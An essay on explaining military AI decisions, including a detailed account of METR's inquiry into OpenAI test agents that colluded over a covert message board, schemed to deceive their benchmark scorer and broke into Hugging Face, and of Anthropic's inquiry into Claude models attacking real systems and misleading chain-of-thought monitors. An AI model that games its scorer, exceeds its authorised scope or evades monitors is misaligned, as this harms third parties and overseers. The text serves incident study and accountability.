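Some methods also suit only some parts of a drone. The Jacobian lens relies on a model's vocabulary, and natural language autoencoders start from copies of the model under study, which have to write descriptions. Both suit a language-model planner but not a control policy that outputs motor commands, because it has no vocabulary and cannot write. An investigator could still use heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders on the control policy.

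The experiments described here used image classifiers, commercial models whose developers had full access, and open-weight models. None involved a fielded military system. Armed forces or their suppliers may have used some of the simpler methods privately, but there appears to be no public account of an investigator using any of them to find out why a fielded weapon or military drone acted as it did.

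## What did investigators learn about motive from the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were doing hacking exercises and no armed force took part, but the investigation is the best-documented public attempt to find out why autonomous agents did something nobody asked them to do. The investigators had to answer the same question as the drone's operator, with much better evidence than he is likely to get. They could read the agents' chains of thought and their messages to one another, and they could question OpenAI's staff.

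### How a test became a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July. About 95% of those later involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

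OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software through the same internal package store. On 8 July, one agent realised that it could create folders there and that other agents could read their names. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the flaw it had to use. It created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using folder names as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

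On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated files. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

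### The investigators and their evidence

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete the new collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them, and nearly all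 the others to an agent in the collection.

OpenAI's selection of the first set could easily have distorted the investigators' view of the agents' motives. A search for signs of a break-in finds agents that are breaking in, but misses much of what the group was doing beforehand. The investigators needed the larger set to reconstruct the projects that led to the attack. The drone's operator would have a similar problem if he kept only the two minutes of data around the detour.

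### Stolen answers or a hidden scorer?

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated. The first public explanation, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that they broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the tasks. That was plausible because the agents were looking for private datasets that might contain solutions.

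The agents could already work out the flags before the Hugging Face attack. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested that the flags came from a standard formula, applied to details of each task with a default key. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that the formula gave the same result. The agents had this method about two days before the attack, so an agent that wanted only the correct flag did not need to steal it.

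The agents held back because they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any approach other than the specified flaw. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they also believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. Stealing a genuine solution would not have helped many of them, because the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. These agents needed to make a forbidden answer look legitimate, and how to do that depended on how the scorer worked.

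OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who knew this might have dismissed the scorer as a motive, because the agents had nothing to gain from studying it. But their false belief still explains what they did, as Othello's does. Similarly, the drone might circle a building because its planner wrongly expects headquarters to reject any survey without close-up images. An operator who knew that headquarters had no such rule might never think of this explanation.

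The agents' earlier actions also support METR's conclusion. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about ways to deceive the scorer. Some agents were trying to replace their target programs with versions they could exploit through the specified flaw, while others worked on altering their transcripts or interfering with the scoring. Agents also set "trip-wires", scripts that would send information to the board when something read the flag file after the agents had submitted their answers. One trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agents would not have needed to do any of this to submit stolen answers.

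The investigators also looked at the reasons in the agents' chains of thought. They had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label the reasons they expressed. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
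| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI agent picked a single main motive for each agent that joined the attack. It classified about 60% as joining to understand or gain access to the scorer, and about 30% as joining to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

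These figures suggest that the first explanation was incomplete, but not entirely wrong. A record of another agent's attempt could contain both a working exploit and clues about how the scorer had treated it, so an agent could download one for either reason. METR acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after an agent found a restricted dataset of such records. The 100 agents in the table also joined after the attack started, so their reasons may differ from those of the few that began it.

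Rerunning the exercise under different conditions could help investigators separate the two motives. They could let some agents reach a dataset that contained solutions but nothing about the scorer, and let others reach one that described the scorer but contained no solutions. They could also tell some agents truthfully that nobody would check their transcripts. If those agents submitted their calculated flags and did not attack Hugging Face, the mistaken belief was probably necessary for the attack.

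### Curiosity or a means to an end?

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like curiosity. One reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and 44 of the 100 agents in the sample received an AI label of opportunistic exploration. METR found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting to share. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of failed attempts might still contain new ideas.

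Excited language is weak evidence of curiosity, because a model that learned from human writing may produce it after any success. A better test is whether an agent keeps looking for information after it is no longer useful. One leading agent asked others to find out whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the ExploitGym target programs. They found no connection, and the leading agent seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

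Another agent compared the benefits and risks of an experiment more explicitly. It had set a trip-wire that might also have tested a way to tamper with the scorer. It estimated that tampering would help only if its calculated flag failed, which it thought was less than 5% likely, while the risk of spoiling its own submission might be over 20%. It deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting. The agent seems to have weighed the value of the information against the risk of getting it, whereas an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

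Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the agents were seeking information to achieve a goal. It does not rule out curiosity, because training might have given them a tendency to explore, which they then explained as serving their tasks.

The agents also weren't always trying to raise their own scores. A trip-wire that reported after an agent had submitted its answer could help only the other agents. Some agents agreed to crash their own target programs in experiments, even though they would almost certainly fail if the experiments went wrong. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for a trip-wire experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

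METR found many passages in which agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers. But an agent that thinks it is already disqualified loses little by volunteering, and some agents may have been following assignments. One wrote that it should "obey collective", and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Comparing how readily agents volunteered when they had not seen their flags, or when nobody had assigned them the work, would help distinguish these explanations.

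The agents seem to have understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to join the attack, and another abandoned a plan to email a dataset's owner after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. An operator who received only short status messages would not have known whether an agent was unaware of the limits of its orders or knowingly exceeded them.

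Some evidence supports trusting the agents' written reasoning. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their chains of thought, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A search of the transcripts found no evidence that agents had considered manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer. These facts make deliberate misreporting less likely, but the agents may still have omitted influences, as models often do in hint experiments.

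### What the inquiry could not establish

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for most of the attack, and had restricted access to it even for its own researchers. The investigators could still read records of what the model's copies had written and done, but they could not question the model or rerun it under changed conditions to test the scorer motive.

The investigators also could not investigate how the agents came to behave this way, because the inquiry did not cover training. OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could therefore connect the attack to impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about the scorer, but they could not explain why these led agents to attack another company instead of reporting that they could not finish. Very few of the agents considered alerting a human, and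 none of them alerted one.

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model explained the context of each passage it selected and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and summarised their findings. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

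METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The copy of Sol that summarised the incident did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second copy suggested that the summary had overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board, but the board consisted of other agents taking part in the attack.

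A reader like this can distort an inquiry into motive. If an agent writes that it needs credentials to help its peers, the reader may record "helping peers" as the agent's motive without asking whether the agent would have taken them anyway. Sol also made more ordinary mistakes. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

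Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR could not rule out that it lied or deliberately misled in its analysis, although the investigators noticed no specific case. Using a different model would have removed this conflict of interest, but another model might also adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reads about. A stronger safeguard would be for people to label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the AI's conclusions, then compare the results. METR did not have time to check the labels in the table of motives in detail, so the 97 and 89 are rough indications.

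But people could not have read this much material in six days. METR thinks human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes, but says AI helped it understand the incident much faster. An army that investigates thousands of drone missions may face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, though one could object that a company under investigation should not choose them. OpenAI had asked to add one of the seven, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. That question turned out to be reasonable, since impossible tasks seem to have led many agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreed scope left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,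 and how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. METR had to paraphrase other passages, so outsiders cannot judge the original wording.

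METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, although it accepted the computing credits. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a critical report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but METR stands by the report's substantive claims.

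This admission is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis. But OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR published findings that were embarrassing to the company. The restrictions limited what the inquiry could explain, but they give much less reason to doubt what it reported.

### METR's questions for future inquiries

In July, before it investigated the attack, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these inquiries or at least review them closely. The Decoder reports that the central questions were which motives drove the behaviour and how they arose from training and the conditions of use. The August inquiry answered only some of METR's more detailed questions:

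| Question in METR's July proposal | Treatment in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Answered |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Answered from transcripts |
| Did the agents deceive people or work together? | Answered from transcripts and messages |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly answered; their effectiveness was out of scope |
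| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the developer's planned remedies address the causes? | Out of scope |

To answer all these questions, METR wanted investigators to have the means to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators would also need complete transcripts or copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI tools. These searches could show, for example, how often similar incidents had occurred in training.

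METR also suggested ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how behaviour changes. For the drone, developers might retrain the system without the simulated missions in which threats were usually hidden under flat roofs. If the retrained system no longer circled flat roofs, those missions had probably caused the behaviour. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggested a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was closer to the narrower kind.

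### Anthropic's later inquiry

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

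The change came partly from an experiment that was not possible with OpenAI's research model. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about as often as without the evidence.

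If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The belief seems to have been largely a justification, though it still had some influence. When Anthropic added a line clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

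Another experiment suggested that the model kept going partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. These reruns began partway through a transcript that already contained questionable behaviour, so they do not show how often the model would behave this way when starting fresh.

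Questioning Mythos 5 was less helpful. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, the reruns revealed a problem that Anthropic had missed when it first read Mythos 5's reasoning.

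Similar incidents had different explanations in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task before attacking a third party. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that 79% of this model's later answers described the target as built for the exercise, while the other 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. These answers are consistent with a genuine mistake, but Anthropic had not yet investigated this incident as thoroughly as the others.

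Anthropic also found that AI monitors could be misled in much the same way as METR's AI readers. A monitor that read chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Another monitor, which could block actions as they happened, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

Anthropic could examine its own training data, but it did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The behaviour appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Outside investigators may therefore be unable to find where a motive came from, even with the access METR wants for them.

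Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published the transcript of its most serious incident so that others could study it. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information. No findings appear to have been published by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that METR's 5 November report is separate from its work on the hacking incidents.

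Anthropic had the right to redact that report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. If a company made similar redactions to an inquiry into motive, outsiders would learn the investigators' conclusions but could not check most of the evidence for them.

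## Can an operator check an explanation before acting on it?

The drone is still circling when its message "checking possible threat" arrives, so its operator may have only seconds to check the explanation, whereas METR's investigators had six days with the transcripts. He has to decide whether to let the drone continue, call it back to the road or warn the troops who are about to use that road.

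In ten seconds, the operator can use the live video and the map to check whether the building in the video is where the map shows the drone, whether the drone is inside its assigned airspace, and whether there is an obvious weapon on the roof. If he is still unsure, he can choose the action that is easiest to undo, such as holding the convoy for a few minutes.

In ten minutes, the operator can compare the roof with last week's images, look the building up in intelligence reports and ask for a view from another aircraft. If he has a copy of the image software on the ground, he can also cover the dark shape in the frame and see whether the threat score falls. But he can't run the dozens of replays needed to distinguish a novelty reward from a learned attraction to flat roofs unless the army has a simulator ready.

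The operator can therefore often find out whether there is a threat, which is all he needs to know to decide whether to warn the convoy. He can seldom find out why the drone went to look, though he needs some idea of the reason to decide whether to trust it for the rest of the mission.

### Evidence an operator can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the machine's recommendation. In one example, an AI system advises whether a maze has a way out. Someone who is told only "yes" has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly, accept the answer if the path is open, and solve the maze only if it isn't. The person and the system together can then do better than either would alone, even if the system makes more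 mistakes than the person.

In another example, a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the label, which praise the special effects and the theme. But the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will probably agree with the label. They can find the mistake only by reading the whole review, which is the work the system was meant to save.

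The message "Checking possible threat" gives the operator nothing to check. Like the highlighted review, a heat map of the roof shows where the software responded but not whether the object is a weapon. An enlarged image of the object, with its position and an older image of the same roof, would let the operator judge that for himself. A clearly visible launcher would confirm the threat, but an empty roof would not show that the building is safe. No image could verify a prediction that the people inside will attack tomorrow. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

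Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness in a single decision. An image of a launcher is useful to the convoy even if the drone found it while looking for novelty, but the image does not show that the drone's message was faithful. They accept that faithful explanations can help people debug or audit a system.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three the pair did do better, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the explanations when the results were already known, and a stronger test would sort them beforehand.

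### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the two military problems the programme chose, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. An analyst might need to know why software had flagged some activity for investigation, and before sending a vehicle on another mission, an operator might need to know how it makes decisions. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

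Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, describes three approaches:

- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a decision tree.
- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand or produces explanations along with its answers.
- Model induction experiments with a finished system from outside and builds a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.

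For the drone, these methods might produce a readable rule for leaving the road, an image network that also labels what it detected on the roof, or a simple formula that predicts most of the drone's detours.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. Users' trust rose further when they could give the system advice, as an operator might by telling the drone to ignore water tanks.

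Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings. The programme also dropped its original plan to test the teams on common problems, so its results do not show which approach works best. Its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. The psychology team had hoped to build a computational model of how explanation works, but found this too difficult and produced descriptive models instead.

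One study shows that people can understand a system without knowing whether it is right. A program looked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in medical images and explained each decision with examples of what it had learned. Radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. A drone operator might similarly learn to predict which roofs the image software will flag without knowing which ones hold weapons.

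### How often researchers test explanations on people

DARPA's emphasis on user studies was unusual. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search of titles and abstracts, for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", reduced these to 253. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation method with people.

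The true share is probably higher. The second search did not include the word "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people.

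Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Others asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable. An army that buys a drone with "explainable" software should therefore ask for results from tests in which operators made decisions like those they will face.

### Overreliance

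Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third quality of an explanation, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. A useful explanation helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can fail to do this by encouraging overreliance, which means accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong.

People may not notice when an explanation makes their decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods believed that it helped them, but they made significantly worse decisions. An operator's belief that the drone's explanations help him is therefore poor evidence that they do.

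In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by asking 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system had judged wrongly. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to accept the verdict or call for more research. Everyone saw how certain the system was and could open the two documents it had used. One group also received a written explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third no real explanation.

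| Group | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the explanations neither reduced nor clearly increased overreliance. But people who received an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. This did little measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations summarised the evidence and most people still read some of it. It could do more harm if a fluent message about the drone's detour led the operator to skip the image that would have shown him a water tank.

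The way a system presents evidence also affects whether people check it. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources in only about a quarter of cases. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, the documents were in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The drone's image should therefore appear beside its message, so that the operator can check it with almost no effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports related research in which changing the effort and benefits of engaging with explanations could reduce mistakes.

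The participants were not soldiers, and nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. The whole session, including the instructions and questionnaires, took about 30 minutes on average, so the five-minute limit probably put little pressure on most of them. The results are more informative about an operator who has ten minutes to check an explanation than about one who has ten seconds.

### Wood's case against overrating explanations

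The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are worth less in combat than many official bodies assume. His argument has six main premises:

1. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows fixed criteria, and its users need to be able to predict it, not to receive explanations from it.
2. Most military AI is simple enough for people to understand already. Some of the exceptions, such as software for air combat between fighter jets, have little opportunity to attack the wrong target.
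3. If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, nobody can use its explanations then. An explanation in advance would have to cover everything the weapon might meet, so it would be either unusably long or incomplete.
4. If somebody does supervise it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one may take too long to read in combat.
5. Explanations may create the impression that anyone can operate the system, so armies may neglect specialised training or treat "explainable" as a box to tick.
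6. Safe use depends mainly on knowing when a particular system is likely to go wrong, and people learn this by training with it.

Wood concludes that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair military AI. He compares a soldier who supervises such a system to the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave, and can predict the dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts a written description would teach a stranger to do the same.

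Wood's example of failure is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, and argues that a more explainable system would not have addressed these causes.

The fourth premise fits Warren and colleagues' finding that a written explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. The fifth is a prediction that armies will cut training when a system explains itself, and Wood offers no data to support it.

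### What explanations can still do

Wood accepts that explanations help engineers find faults, but that work matters more to operators than his argument suggests. A handler can rely on years of experience because the dog changes slowly, whereas a software update can change the drone overnight, and the operator's experience with the old version may then mislead him. Engineers who examine what drives the new version's decisions could warn him before its first mission. Wood also assumes that the system does not learn during use, so his argument would not cover a drone that updates its novelty predictor in flight.

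Familiarity also covers only the situations the handler has seen. If the drone has learned to seek out flat roofs, an operator who can predict its behavior perfectly in one district may still be surprised by it in another.

Deliberate sabotage is a harder case for Wood. An enemy who tampers with an image network's training can make it work normally until a certain pattern appears, and then misclassify the image. Ordinary practice would not reveal the tampering unless the pattern happened to come up. Turek describes a tool from DARPA's programme that helps a person find and test possible trigger patterns. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than the available automated systems.

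Explanations can also be part of the training that Wood wants. An operator who has seen during practice flights that water tanks raise the threat score knows when to doubt a high score. Even the Vincennes incident does not fully support the contrast between explanation and teamwork, because a poor interface was among its causes. An interface that shows the operator the relevant evidence counts as a form of explanation by Fok and Weld's standard, and it might help a crew notice a mistake in time.

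### What a human's approval shows

Witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that having a person approve each decision may not be enough to ensure human control of military AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Armies often cite this approval in response to doubts about the technology.

Whether an officer can check an explanation depends partly on how much time he has. Suppose that targeting software sends him 40 recommendations an hour and he needs three minutes to check each one, so he can check only 20. If he approves all 40, half of his approvals rest only on the software's recommendation, and the record does not show which half. Faster software would lead to more approvals but no more checks. The army could record which images he opened and for how long, but this would show only that he had the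 chance to notice a mistake.

A better measure is how much more often people approve good recommendations than bad ones. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, so they were about twice as likely to accept a verdict when the system was right. If the system had been wrong one time in ten and people had accepted its verdicts at the same rates, their review would have cut the share of wrong verdicts from 10% to about 5% of those accepted, but it would also have held back about a quarter of the correct ones.

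An army could measure how well its officers catch wrong recommendations by planting some in realistic exercises. If an officer approves 98% of the correct recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones, his approval is almost no evidence that a target is correct, even if he is legally responsible for it. The planted mistakes should resemble the software's real ones, and officers should not be able to tell the exercise from ordinary work. The mistakes should also be rare, because an officer who expects half of the recommendations to be wrong will probably check more carefully than one who has seen the software get the last 200 right.

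## What can a military inquiry establish after harm has been done?

Suppose an artillery unit receives the drone's message, "checking possible threat", fires on the building and kills a family living there. An inquiry then has to establish who did what, whether anyone broke the law and how to prevent another such attack, whereas the operator only had to decide what to do next. The inquiry has months instead of minutes, but it depends on the records that people kept.

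### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, requires states to repress its gravest breaches and suppress other violations, so states must investigate them. An analysis in Just Security explains that the law does not specify how to investigate. Each state decides what evidence to collect and how much is enough, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that states "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve it.

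Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove that an attack broke the law. Attackers break the law if, for example, they deliberately target civilians, or attack despite expecting civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the attackers took a lawful risk, whether nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or whether someone could have foreseen and prevented it. The answer depends on what people knew, or had reason to know, when they acted.

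Knowing why the drone acted can help an inquiry establish whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. If the drone had learned to seek out flat roofs and its developers had seen this in test flights, they had reason to know that it would stop at harmless buildings and report them as possible threats. If its positioning failed for the first time that day, perhaps nobody could have known. The drone sends the same message in both cases, but only in the first could someone have prevented the deaths by passing on a test report.

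According to Just Security, AI makes it harder to establish what people knew. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly when, where or against whom it will use force. Some decisions that lead to an attack are also made long before it, including by programmers and engineers. Harm is then more likely to come from poor training, too little testing or reliance on narrow data than from one person's misconduct. An investigator who looks only for a guilty individual may find none and call the deaths an accident. Critics have often accused states of reaching that conclusion too readily.

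Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it has long reviewed weapons under its own rules. The file from such a review is useful to an inquiry because it should show which conditions the army tested and which faults it knew about. But if the supplier has updated the drone's software since the review, the file may describe a different version from the one that flew.

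National policies add some requirements. Just Security describes "traceable AI" as a priority in US positions on responsible military use. Personnel should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", and processes should provide transparent, auditable data. An army could meet this standard with trained staff and good records even if nobody could say why the drone's image software gave the roof a high threat score. Traceability lets an investigator reconstruct what happened, but he may still need experiments to explain why it happened.

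### Would a weapon that nobody can explain be unlawful?

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Existing law arguably already rules out using them. Before an attack, a commander must do what he feasibly can to check that the target is military, and must estimate the harm to civilians. If the weapon chooses its own targets, he can do this only if he can foresee how it will choose in the place where he sends it. When nobody knows which features of a scene make the weapon attack, tests in one district may not show what it will do in the next. The commander would then be taking an unknown risk with civilians' lives, even if the weapon happened to hit a soldier.

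The duty to investigate is another argument. After a harmful attack by such a weapon, the state might be unable to tell a violation from an accident, and so be unable to suppress violations. Just Security argues more cautiously that responsibility becomes harder to trace to a person if a state designs or uses a weapon in a way that prevents effective investigation.

The main reply, from Wood, is that people who have tested a weapon and trained with it can often predict what it will do without an explanation. Armies also rely on soldiers whose decisions they cannot fully explain. Under a strict requirement for explanations, an army might have to replace a network that recognises ambulances well with a simple rule that everyone understands but that makes more mistakes.

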